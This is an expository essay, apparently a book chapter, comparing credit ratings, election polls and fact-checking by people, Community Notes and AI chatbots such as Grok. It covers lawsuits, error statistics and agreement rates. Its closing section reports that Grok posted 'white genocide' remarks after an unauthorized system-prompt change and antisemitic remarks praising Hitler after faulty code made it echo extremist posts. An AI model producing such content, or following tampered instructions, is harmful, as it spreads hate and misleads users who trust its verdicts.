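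On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, SEC staff responded to a request from Ford's finance company by saying they would not recommend enforcement against issuers who left credit ratings out of their prospectuses. The relief was supposed to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. The agencies avoided the new liability and kept their business, because investors could still find the ratings elsewhere.

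The rating agencies called their ratings opinions both before and after July 2010, and issuers paid them throughout. When the law changed that month, the agencies changed their behaviour within days. This is one of the few episodes in the history of ratings in which a single influence, the threat of liability, can be separated from the others.

### Ratings today

Issuers still pay for most ratings. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, an agency must attest in writing with each rating that its other business activities did not influence the grade. Agencies must also keep sales staff out of rating decisions and publish figures showing how often securities with each grade later defaulted or changed grade. In the EU, investors have been able to claim damages since 2013 if an agency breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affects a rating they relied on.

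S&P's standard disclaimer now describes ratings as statements of opinion on the date they are expressed, not statements of fact. Users can also find a promise of independence in the attestation and a default rate in the regulatory filings. The default rate is the most useful of the three for judging how much to trust a rating, but it can be misleading. A table of AAA defaults published in 2006 would have looked excellent, because house prices had been rising for years and the older securities had not yet been through a national fall in prices.

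### How much the promise of objectivity explains

Half of the government's case rested on the word "objective," but Carter's ruling suggests that the detailed rules around it mattered more. Without the word or the rules, prosecutors could still have argued that S&P didn't believe its ratings, but they would have had to prove what its analysts thought about hundreds of separate CDOs. So the description probably made the suit easier to bring and the settlement larger, though nobody can say by how much.

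The language of truth-finding explains much less about S&P's own conduct. The company slowed down its new model after a bank warned that S&P would lose business, and colleagues of the head of surveillance said the same fear delayed the downgrades. The code prohibited commercial influence on ratings and evidently failed to prevent it. The conflict of interest may also explain the code, since an agency paid by sellers has to persuade buyers that the fees don't affect its ratings. If so, the conflict led to both the language and the bad ratings.

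Regulation explains much of the reliance on ratings. Constantine notes that many regulated investors could buy only securities with certain grades from officially recognised agencies, so they needed the AAA rating whether or not they believed it. Carter asks whether the ratings had any value as predictors. Constantine's point suggests that a grade could help to sell a bond even if it predicted nothing.

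## Election polls that missed

Pollsters have told courts that a poll is only an estimate, and so far they have won. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, told a federal court that nobody should have relied on its promises of objectivity, and the judge let the fraud case go ahead. Pollsters also learn how wrong they were much sooner than rating agencies do, usually within days, and they have been explaining their misses in public since the 1930s.

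### From a sample to an estimate

To estimate how a state will vote, a pollster needs a way to reach its voters, such as random telephone numbers. Interviewers ask the people who answer whether they will vote and for whom. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample resembles the expected electorate, and uses the weighted shares as the estimate. For example, if men are 40% of the sample but half of the electorate, each man's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each woman's as 0.83.

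Sampling error is the error that arises by chance because the pollster spoke to only some voters. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a candidate's share p is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a candidate near 50%, that is about 3 points. The margin on the lead between two candidates with shares p₁ and p₂ is 1.96√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), which is nearly twice as large in a close race. Newspapers usually print the margin for a single candidate's share, although most readers want to know about the lead.

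Other errors don't shrink as the sample grows. *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Association for Public Opinion Research* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court by the main US professional body for pollsters, describes three of them. Coverage error arises when the pollster has no way to reach some voters, as when a landline poll leaves out many young voters. Nonresponse error arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Measurement error arises when people answer wrongly, for example by overstating how likely they are to vote. Response rates can be as low as 1 or 2%, so a pollster may have to contact 100,000 people to interview 1,000.

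Weighting can reduce these errors or add to them. Pollsters can match a sample of adults to the census, but there is no census of the people who will vote, so they have to guess who those people will be. The printed margin of error covers none of these errors. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared thousands of late polls with the results and found that typical errors were about twice as large as the printed margins implied.

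### The final Iowa Poll of 2024

J. Ann Selzer had been the main pollster for the *Des Moines Register* since 1987. Her last poll before the 2024 election, published on 2 November, put Kamala Harris ahead of Donald Trump in Iowa by 47% to 44%. Other surveys had Trump comfortably ahead, but Selzer's record was so good that *Fortune* covered the result under the headline "Poll with oracle-like status delivers stunning warning for Trump" (Ma, 2024). Trump won the state by 55.7% to 42.5%, according to the Iowa politics site Bleeding Heartland (2024), so the poll missed the margin by about 16 points.

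Selzer's firm interviewed 1,038 Iowans, including 808 likely voters. The stated margin of error was 3.4 points, according to the University of Virginia's Center for Politics, and the margin of error on the lead works out at about 6.6. Sampling error could plausibly explain the poll if Trump had really been ahead by 3 points, but not if he was ahead by 13. The miss was nearly five standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one poll in 300,000.

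AAPOR's brief defends outliers as statistically inevitable, since about one sound poll in 20 will land outside its margin. That is a good defence of a poll that misses by 7 or 8 points, but it does little for the Iowa Poll, which missed by 16. If total error is usually about twice the sampling error, however, a 16-point miss is roughly a one-in-60 event, and a few would be unsurprising among the 291 state presidential polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. These figures don't excuse the Iowa Poll, but they do rule out bad luck in the sampling and direct attention to who answered, how the firm weighted them and whether anyone changed their mind.

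A small difference in response rates could have produced the error. If one in 50 Harris supporters answered the phone and agreed to talk, and only one in 70 Trump supporters did, an electorate that favoured Trump by 13 points would have looked like one that favoured Harris by 3. Nobody has shown that this happened. But with those response rates, a poll of 80,000 people would have given the same wrong result, with a published margin of error of about a third of a point.

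Selzer weighted only by age, sex and congressional district. Many other pollsters in 2024 also weighted by how people said they had voted in 2020, but Selzer didn't because she had not found people's recall very reliable. When an outside site, PollFair, reweighted her sample using past election data, the result moved by 9 points. A shift of that size towards Trump would have put him ahead by 6, leaving about 7 points of the miss unexplained.

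Selzer called it "the biggest miss of my career" and published a 19-page review, along with the weights and detailed results for groups of voters. The review found "no likely single culprit". When an interviewer on PBS's *Iowa Press* later asked what had gone wrong, she said, "We don't know." She stopped polling elections soon after, though she said she had told the *Register* more than a year earlier that she would not renew her contract.

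Selzer looked for a cause of the miss, where a pollster who thinks statistically might have counted it as one of the errors to expect over a long career. In her first account of the failure, quoted in The Independent's *Ann Selzer explains why her very wrong Iowa poll may have helped* (2024), she wrote that her philosophy was to take her "best shot at revealing the truth of a future event". She added that the same method had shown healthy Trump leads in 2016 and 2020. Her belief that polls reveal the truth may have made her keener to explain the error, but almost any pollster would have felt obliged to explain a miss that made national news.

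### Forecasts as proof of a science

George Gallup made his name in 1936 by correctly predicting that President Franklin Roosevelt would be reelected. The *Literary Digest* had collected more than two million postal ballots, which pointed to a defeat for Roosevelt. Gallup used a much smaller sample, chosen to resemble the electorate, and promised newspapers their money back if he was less accurate than the *Digest*. Roosevelt won by a landslide, and Gallup and his rivals Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley presented their work as a new science of public opinion. Correct forecasts also helped them advertise their market research, whose accuracy clients could not easily check.

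In 1948 all three predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Roper was so sure that in September he declared the contest all but over. Truman won by more than 4 points.

According to his organisation's record, Gallup underestimated Roosevelt's share of the vote by nearly 7 points in 1936 and Truman's by a little over 5 in 1948. Yet the public regarded the 1936 poll as a triumph and the 1948 poll as a disaster, because it judged them by whether they had named the winner. The pollsters had encouraged that test, which worked in their favour until an election was close enough for an ordinary error to put the wrong candidate ahead.

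The Social Science Research Council, a body that organises academic research, set up a committee within weeks, and the pollsters opened their files to it. The full findings appeared in *The Pre-Election Polls of 1948* (Mosteller, Hyman and colleagues, 1949). The committee found two broad kinds of fault. First, the pollsters had let interviewers choose whom to question within quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, and the samples contained too many educated people. Second, the pollsters had misjudged what undecided voters would do and missed a late shift towards Truman. The records were not detailed enough for the committee to say exactly how much each fault had contributed.

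The committee also thought the pollsters had claimed more for their forecasts than the method could support and had given the public too little warning of how uncertain they were. Afterwards, according to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, pollsters changed how they wrote about polls as well as how they conducted them, and kept interviewing until the day before the election. They also moved gradually from quotas to random sampling. But the pollsters faced public humiliation, an outside inquiry and anxious clients at the same time, and any of these could have forced the same changes even if they had claimed less for their forecasts.

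### What AAPOR's reviews found

AAPOR has reviewed the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. Its latest review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), recalculated the earlier errors by a common method. The figures below are average errors, in percentage points, on the lead in polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. A positive signed error means the polls overstated the Democrat's position, and the absolute error ignores direction.

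| Average error | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National polls, absolute | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| National polls, signed | −3.0 | +1.0 | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| State polls, absolute | 3.2 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| State polls, signed | −1.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +2.6 |

When polls miss in both directions, their signed errors largely cancel. In 2024 the 60 national polls had an average absolute error of 2.6 points and an average signed error of 2.5, so nearly all of them must have erred towards Harris. The errors were again correlated, so averaging the polls would have removed hardly any of the error.

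*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the U.S.* (Kennedy et al., 2017) found that national polls had done well but many state polls had been badly wrong. In several decisive states, voters who decided late strongly favored Trump. College graduates were also more willing to answer polls and more likely to support Hillary Clinton, and many state pollsters had not weighted by education. The review found no consistent sign that "shy" Trump voters had lied to interviewers. Pollsters weighted by education much more often afterwards.

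That repair did not prevent a larger error in 2020. Clinton and colleagues (2021), in *2020 Pre-Election Polling*, ruled out the main explanations for the 2016 error, since pollsters had weighted by education and few voters had decided late. They suspected that Trump's supporters, or some kinds of Republican, had been less willing to take part in polls, but couldn't confirm this without knowing the opinions of people who had refused to give them. AAPOR's advice that year was partly about language. It warned that polls "are often misinterpreted as precise predictions" and that most lack the precision to call a fairly close contest (quoted in Good Morning America, *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*).

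Pasek and colleagues found that state presidential polls in 2024 had their smallest average error since 1944, although they understated Republican support for the third presidential election running. This was partly because turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, while most pollsters had assumed that the electorate would be distributed much as before. The polls also overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters. No single choice of method guaranteed accuracy. It remains unclear whether polls will continue to understate Republican support when Trump is no longer a candidate. The errors in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when he was not on the ballot, were small and went in opposite directions.

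Some of the improvement may not come from measuring public opinion better. Polls by Republican firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but not in 2022. Pasek and colleagues point out that firms which usually publish figures favourable to Republicans will do well in any year when the average poll leans Democratic.

Weighting by past votes raises a similar doubt. Most people voted the same way in 2024 as in 2020, so a poll anchored to the previous election should do well until many of them change their minds. Selzer's lighter weighting made it easier for her polls to pick up a surprising shift, but in 2024 it also let her publish one that hadn't happened. In New York's 2025 mayoral primary, by contrast, the surprising poll was right. According to AAPOR's brief, only one firm foresaw Zohran Mamdani's success. It had weighted for a much younger electorate than in the past, and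 people dismissed its poll as a wild outlier.

### Chances of winning

Since 2008, forecasters have increasingly combined polls into a single probability that a candidate will win. This probability is a statistical description, but readers often misread it. If a candidate leads by 4 points, and errors on the lead have a standard deviation of 3 points, her expected share of a two-party vote is 52% and her chance of winning is about 91%. The 91% sounds like a landslide, though it comes from the same forecast as the 52%.

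*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people read forecasts of a hypothetical Senate race when these were given as an expected vote share with a margin of error, as a probability of winning, or as both. People who saw the probability were more certain that the leading candidate would win, and some confused it with the vote share. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost them a little money and a win for their side earned them more. They voted less often when the stated probability heavily favored one side, but changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

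We can't infer from a game with small stakes how many people stayed home in a real election, and the study's evidence about turnout in 2016 is only correlational. Its result on certainty matters more here. People's trust can be badly calibrated even when the description is statistical and the number is correct, so a forecaster who wants readers to take the chance of an upset seriously would do better to show the expected vote share and its margin.

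### Two lawsuits over one poll

The day after the Iowa Poll was published, and before the election result was known, Trump called it "fake" at a rally and said that such polls "should be illegal", Little Village reported. In December 2024 he sued Selzer, her firm, the *Register* and its owner, Gannett, for consumer fraud. He asked for triple damages and an injunction against future "deceptive" polls. The Iowa statute concerns deception in the sale or advertising of consumer merchandise. FIRE, the free-speech group whose lawyers defended Selzer, says on its *Trump v. Selzer* page that the law is meant for conduct like rolling back the odometer on a used car.

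Dennis Donnelly, who paid $69.99 a year for the paper, brought a separate suit on behalf of all its subscribers. Federal judge Rebecca Ebinger dismissed it in November 2025. In her *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa, 2025), she held that Donnelly had to meet the "actual malice" standard, as investors suing over published credit ratings often had to do. He needed facts suggesting that Selzer and the paper knew the poll was false or seriously doubted it, and the size of the miss was not enough.

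Donnelly argued that an honest error this large had a one in 3.5 million chance. Ebinger replied that the figure holds only if the sample represented the electorate, and she cited PollFair's nine-point shift as a sign that polls disagree because they weight their samples differently. She rejected the inference of fraud by distinguishing sampling error from other kinds of error.

Ebinger also found that nobody had made a false statement. The *Register* had published a full account of its method, and Donnelly didn't claim that Selzer had departed from it or altered the answers. By his reasoning, other polls he had praised, which put Trump ahead by 7 to 9 points, would also have been fraudulent, because Trump won by 13. Ebinger compared Donnelly's claim to an earlier attempt to hold the Weather Channel liable for a bad forecast.

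Donnelly appealed to the Eighth Circuit. In April 2026 AAPOR filed its brief there in support of the pollster, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed another with 46 news and media organisations. The committee argues that a poll is an opinion based on disclosed facts and that the actual malice standard would protect it even if a court considered it false.

Trump's case took longer because he wanted it in state court. He filed a new version there on 30 June 2025, one day before Iowa put into effect a law designed to speed up the dismissal of suits over public speech. Judge Scott Beattie dismissed the case on 23 September 2026, citing "two independent reasons".

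The Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2026) gives two reasons for dismissing the suit. First, the First Amendment bars the claims because the poll and the reporting on it were not commercial speech. They also did not fit the exception for fraud, since the poll was not a provably false statement of fact and no plaintiff had parted with anything in reliance on it. Second, the suit failed under Iowa's own law even without the Constitution. On the consumer-fraud claim, the plaintiffs had alleged no act that the statute prohibits, no measurable loss and no reliance. The dismissal prevents them from refiling the case, but a spokesperson said Trump would take it to the Iowa Supreme Court, as Belin (2026) reports in *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level*.

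### Estimates or political speech

The constitutional protection of political speech probably did more to produce these results than the description of polls as estimates. If the *Register* had printed the poll under the headline "The truth about Iowa" and left out the method, Donnelly would have had a better argument that the paper misled him, but he would still have needed evidence that it knew or suspected the poll was wrong. Trump would still have been suing over political reporting, and he still would not have lost money by relying on it.

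The description did provide a second defence. Ebinger's finding that nobody made a false statement rests on what the *Register* told its readers, and Beattie's view that the poll was not provably false depends partly on what kind of statement a poll is. This defence could be the more important one for a pollster outside politics. If a market researcher sells a company a badly wrong survey of its customers, the company has paid for it and relied on it, and the court will look closely at what the researcher promised. An AI service that sells verdicts to a town council is in much the same position as the researcher.

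AAPOR's brief claims more than it needs to when it says that polling is "not a falsifiable statement of fact". Nobody can know exactly how Iowans would have voted on the days when Selzer's firm was calling them, but AAPOR's own reviewers score polls against election results, and the association now says that the polls gave a largely accurate picture in 2024. If it accepts results as evidence that polls were right, it must also accept them as evidence of error. Pasek and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that not every pollster is trying to predict the vote, but Selzer said that she was.

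AAPOR's better argument is that pollsters who could be sued whenever they missed would have good reason to withhold unusual results or adjust them towards everyone else's. Polling averages would be less accurate, and readers would see agreement that the pollsters had manufactured. Operators of any mechanism who report its error honestly could reasonably ask for similar protection.

That protection need not cover an operator that misdescribes its own procedure. The government had evidence that S&P let business concerns interfere with ratings after promising not to. Donnelly didn't allege that Selzer had broken her published rules. If she had secretly reweighted the sample to help Harris, calling the result an estimate would not have made it honest, and the secret change would have been good evidence of actual malice.

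## Fact-checking by people and by AI

Fact-checkers promise more than pollsters do. PolitiFact, a well-known American fact-checking site, rates politicians' statements on its Truth-O-Meter and asks for donations with the words "Our only agenda is to publish the truth." The appeal appears at the top of Sherman's *Supreme Court denies review of case by group founded by RFK Jr* (2025), an article about an advocacy group that sued PolitiFact's owner over a vaccine fact-check and lost. Fact-checkers also learn less about their mistakes than pollsters do, because few fact-checks are ever tested by an event like an election. Researchers therefore mostly measure how often fact-checkers agree with each other.

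### From a claim to a rating

Editors at fact-checking organisations look for claims that evidence can settle, that many people have seen and that matter to the public. The claims they choose are overwhelmingly false. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) counted the ratings that 39 fact-checking organisations had given to about 116,000 claims and found that only 8% were "true". The big exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and confirmed the claim in 73.7% of its checks. Because fact-checkers don't pick statements at random, a politician's "false" ratings are poor evidence of how often that politician says false things.

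The checker then has to decide what the claim means. Suppose the 1998 flood covered the access road to the developer's site but stopped short of the field. Whether the site "has never flooded" depends on whether the road is part of the site. The checker will usually go by what an ordinary reader would understand, and the developer will usually reply that they meant something narrower.

To gather evidence, a fact-checker might phone the speaker, read public records, consult experts or trace a photograph to its source. The checker has to choose which experts to trust and when to stop looking.

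A fact-check's rating sums up its findings in a word or two. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts and gave them six ratings to choose from: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it. Two careful people with the same evidence can easily disagree about whether a half-truth is "Partly False" or only "Missing Context".

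Most large fact-checkers also publish rules for correcting their mistakes. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers around the world, requires its members to have a public corrections policy, follow it openly and try to make sure readers see the corrected version. PolitiFact's policy is that editors vote again if an error might change a rating. If the rating changes, they rewrite the article, explain the change at the top and archive the old version. Under Meta's programme, someone who objected to a rating had to appeal to the organisation that gave it.

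These rules fit the description of fact-checking as truth-finding well, because they require checkers to correct even a single false verdict, however good their overall record. But they depend on somebody noticing the error, since the IFCN's code does not require members to recheck a random sample of old ratings. Someone who saw only the label on Facebook may also never see a correction on the checker's own site.

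### A fact-check in public and an opinion in court

In September 2020 the journalist John Stossel posted a video on Facebook about that year's California forest fires. Facebook labelled it "Missing Context" and linked to an article by Climate Feedback, a website run by the French non-profit Science Feedback. The article called the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change" misleading. Stossel objected that he had never made that claim. In the video he said climate change had made things worse but bad policies were the biggest cause. After Facebook labelled a second video "Partly False" the following spring, he sued Meta and Science Feedback for defamation.

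Facebook's website told users that fact-checkers would "review content, check its facts, and rate its accuracy". In court, Meta argued that the fact-checkers' labels "constitute protected opinion", which the conservative magazine The Federalist (2021) presented as a quiet confession.

Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi accepted the argument and dismissed the case in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). She held that the labels reflected "a subjective judgment about the accuracy and reliability" of what the videos asserted, and that calling the process a fact-check did not make its result a statement of objective fact. She also noted that both labels led to articles explaining them, and that Stossel had not identified a false statement in either. Stossel said he would not have sued if the defendants had told the public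 that they were only disagreeing about scientific opinion. DeMarchi replied in a footnote that he had cited no authority requiring them to mark their labels as opinion.

In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, the law professor Eric Goldman supports the result but thinks it may baffle non-lawyers. He compares it to the puffery defence, which courts can accept despite persuasive evidence that the puffery influenced buyers. He wonders whether a survey would find that users took the labels for facts or for opinions.

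Meta's defence comes close to changing how it describes fact-checking, though less close than The Federalist's headline suggests. In defamation law, "opinion" covers any statement that doesn't assert a provable fact, including an expert's judgment based on weeks of research. Meta could therefore make this defence without conceding that the checkers had been careless or that their ratings were a matter of taste.

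DeMarchi's reasoning is less convincing for the second video than for the first. A claim that a video contains "factual inaccuracies" sounds like one that evidence could prove or disprove, but she held that it wasn't. Her point about the linked articles is stronger, because readers who can see the reasons can judge the rating for themselves. That argument would not help a service that told a council a claim about the flood was "true" without giving reasons.

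Goldman also warns that explaining a fact-check can provoke a lawsuit, because it gives an unhappy user more to object to. The explanations helped win this case, but an operator that heeds only Goldman's warning might protect itself by giving users less information.

Facebook treated the ratings as more than opinions when it decided what people would see. It showed posts rated False, Altered or Partly False to fewer users, and it told Stossel it was also restricting his "Missing Context" video. He alleged that the second label had cut his advertising revenue from about $10,000 a month to $5,500. The case ended before anyone tested that figure.

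### The arbiter of truth

Meta also used the programme's structure to distance itself from the ratings. In a court filing quoted by The Federalist, it said the checkers' independence was "designed to ensure that Meta does not become the arbiter of truth". Meta defined the ratings, flagged possible misinformation and decided the penalties, while the checkers chose the rating. This had the advantage that a company with commercial and political interests did not decide which posts were true, but a user with a complaint faced two organisations, each responsible for only part of the decision.

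Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the same phrase when he ended the programme in the United States in January 2025. According to Nieman Lab, he said Meta had tried to address concerns about misinformation "without becoming the arbiters of truth", but that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. He also complained of too many mistakes and too much censorship.

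Part of this criticism blamed fact-checkers for Meta's own moderation. Zuckerberg argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people, but he was talking about Meta's moderation systems, and PolitiFact pointed out that the fact-checking programme did not remove posts. Neil Brown, the president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Poynter (2025), "Fact-checkers never censored anything. And Meta always held the cards." He was right about removal, but that doesn't answer people like Stossel, who complained that Facebook had hidden their posts from most of their audience.

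The charge of bias is harder to settle. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the bias lay in what the organisations chose to check, but neither he nor Zuckerberg gave examples or data, according to PolitiFact. A checker can rate every claim correctly and still be unfair by examining one party's statements more often. But unequal numbers of "false" ratings don't prove biased selection, because one party's politicians may make more false claims. To tell the two explanations apart, Meta would have needed independent checks on a random sample of both parties' posts.

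In *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025), the International Fact-Checking Network replied that the programme had protected millions of users from hoaxes and conspiracy theories. The timing also suggests a political motive. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Zuckerberg, who had visited him at Mar-a-Lago, called the election a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. It would therefore be rash to conclude that the programme failed because fact-checkers had promised the truth.

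In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes as a replacement for professional fact-checking in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked it to keep fact-checking as well, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

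The replacement, Community Notes, began on the social network X, then called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every dispute, so X looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both like. The core of its scoring formula predicts each rating like this:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

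Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The note's helpfulness after allowing for these factors is iₙ, and X displays a note only if iₙ is high enough. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody asks the raters about their politics.

A simplified example, which ignores μ and the raters' generosity, shows what this does. Suppose one camp has a viewpoint of +1 and the other −1. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note, and 90% of them find it helpful. Ten people from the second camp also rate it, and only one finds it helpful. Overall, 82% of the raters liked the note, but its iₙ is 0.5, the midpoint between 90% and 10%. A second note has 50 raters from each camp, and 70% of each camp's raters find it helpful. Its iₙ is 0.7, higher than the first note's, even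 though a smaller share of its raters liked it.

This procedure reduces correlated errors that come from shared politics. It doesn't correct mistakes that both camps make, and it can block an accurate note that one camp dislikes. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends on its tone and sources as well as its accuracy. When a note is displayed, people who usually disagree have found it helpful. This is decent evidence that the note is accurate, but X has not ruled on whether the post is true.

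The absence of a note is much weaker evidence than a displayed note. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that X users had asked the AI chatbot Grok to verify in January and February 2026. By October, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display. Notes were displayed on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had called false and on 1.6% of those it had called true. If Grok was right, a displayed note would raise the chance that one of these posts is false from 49% to about 81%, while the lack of a displayed note would lower it only to 47%.

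X's rules also prevent Community Notes from confirming that a post is true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes saying that one of these posts was "not misleading", but X displayed none of them, because its published code excludes such notes however highly people rate them. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than they did notes criticising a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X stopped giving "not misleading" notes a status in 2022 because raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed, but these notes still can't earn the "helpful" status required for display. X says it plans to allow this.

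A post may have no note because nobody noticed it, because raters disagreed, or because every contributor who looked at it believed it. Readers can't tell which, but they may still draw a conclusion. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe headlines without labels. Meta describes the system as "adding context", which is more modest than "fact-checking" but doesn't help readers interpret a missing note.

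Coverage is low on Meta's platforms too. The company reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half in the United States. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculated that this is about one note for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

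### How an AI model checks a claim

Many X users now ask an AI to check a post instead of waiting for a note. Anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok or the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

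An automated check has three main stages. First, the system turns the claim into search queries and retrieves web pages or other posts. The model then judges the claim using those documents, its training, and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). Finally, it writes an answer, which may or may not reveal what it relied on.

Retrieval can fail by finding bad sources or missing good ones. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles on them. After it published an article about fake images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini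 model used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

The quality of the documents a model is given seems to matter more than how long it reasons. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Longer reasoning helped very little and web search helped moderately, but supplying PolitiFact's own summaries helped far more than either.

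That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the summaries largely give away the answer. It shows that models can apply a human fact-check once they have found it, which is useful when an old rumour comes back. A new claim has no fact-check to find, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that performance on breaking news could be worse. If platforms replace human checkers with chatbots, they may remove some of the chatbots' best evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Grok citing Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that published 92 checks and reports during six weeks of war in Iran.

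Grok often doesn't name its sources. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered about, though it gave a mixed verdict on another 20%. Human checkers abstain far more, because they choose which claims to check. A system that answers every request has to answer some before good evidence exists.

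Grok's willingness to confirm claims is an advantage, however. When it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. This helps people who doubt accurate claims, whom Community Notes and most professional fact-checkers neglect, but only if the verdicts are right. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that people became less likely to believe true headlines that an early version of ChatGPT had wrongly called false.

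### How often AI and human checkers agree

Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Wack and Warren report newer results from the same project, in which three professional checkers rated 188 posts:

| Who is compared | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X and a human checker | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and a human checker | 100 | 57.7% |
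| Two human checkers | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 and a human checker | 188 | 57.9% |
| Two human checkers | 188 | 59.3% |

The 54.5% figure measures how often Grok agreed with human checkers, who also make mistakes, so it is not Grok's accuracy. Suppose the only ratings were true and false, and each human checker erred independently. Two checkers who are each right with probability a would then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For that to equal 64%, a must be about 76%, so even an AI model that was always right would agree with a human checker only 76% of the time. The real scale also allowed intermediate ratings, and disagreement about those is much less serious than disagreement about whether a claim is true or false. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated, but directly contradicted each other on only 13.6%.

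In the first comparison, both chatbots agreed with the humans significantly less often than the humans agreed with each other. But versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's API, the interface for programmers, agreed with the humans more often, at a rate not significantly different from the humans' agreement with each other. So an operator can't assume that a model's test score applies to the product built on it. People on X were relying on the public bot, which may have had different instructions or searched differently.

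In the newer comparison, Grok-3 almost matches the humans, partly because the humans agreed less often on these posts. With 188 posts, sampling error alone is roughly 7 points either way, so the 1.4-point gap is little evidence of a real difference. xAI has since released several newer models, and current versions may well do better.

These figures make it hard to describe fact-checking as simply reporting the truth. If professionals agree on a rating only about 60% of the time, many verdicts depend on who does the checking. This doesn't make the facts a matter of opinion, because people who agree that the site flooded in 1998 may still disagree about whether a developer who overlooked the flood deserves "false" or "partly false". A fact-checker that published its rate of agreement alongside its ratings would give readers a better idea of how far to trust each label.

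Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading an AI fact-check improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's checks but not to Perplexity's. This is some of the best evidence that information about a checker can change how people respond to its verdicts. But Grok's name probably reminded participants of Musk's politics, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an operator kept the name and changed only its claims about truth.

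### Grok and the promise to seek the truth

Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Twice in 2025, the bot failed so publicly that xAI had to explain itself:

| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Grok posted | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, in reply to unrelated posts | Antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler |
| Cause named by xAI | An "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt | Outdated code, live for 16 hours, that led Grok to echo extremist posts |
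| Repairs announced | Stricter review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring | Removal of the code and a redesign of the surrounding system |
| What xAI published | Grok's system prompts, on the website GitHub | A new system prompt and the instructions it blamed |

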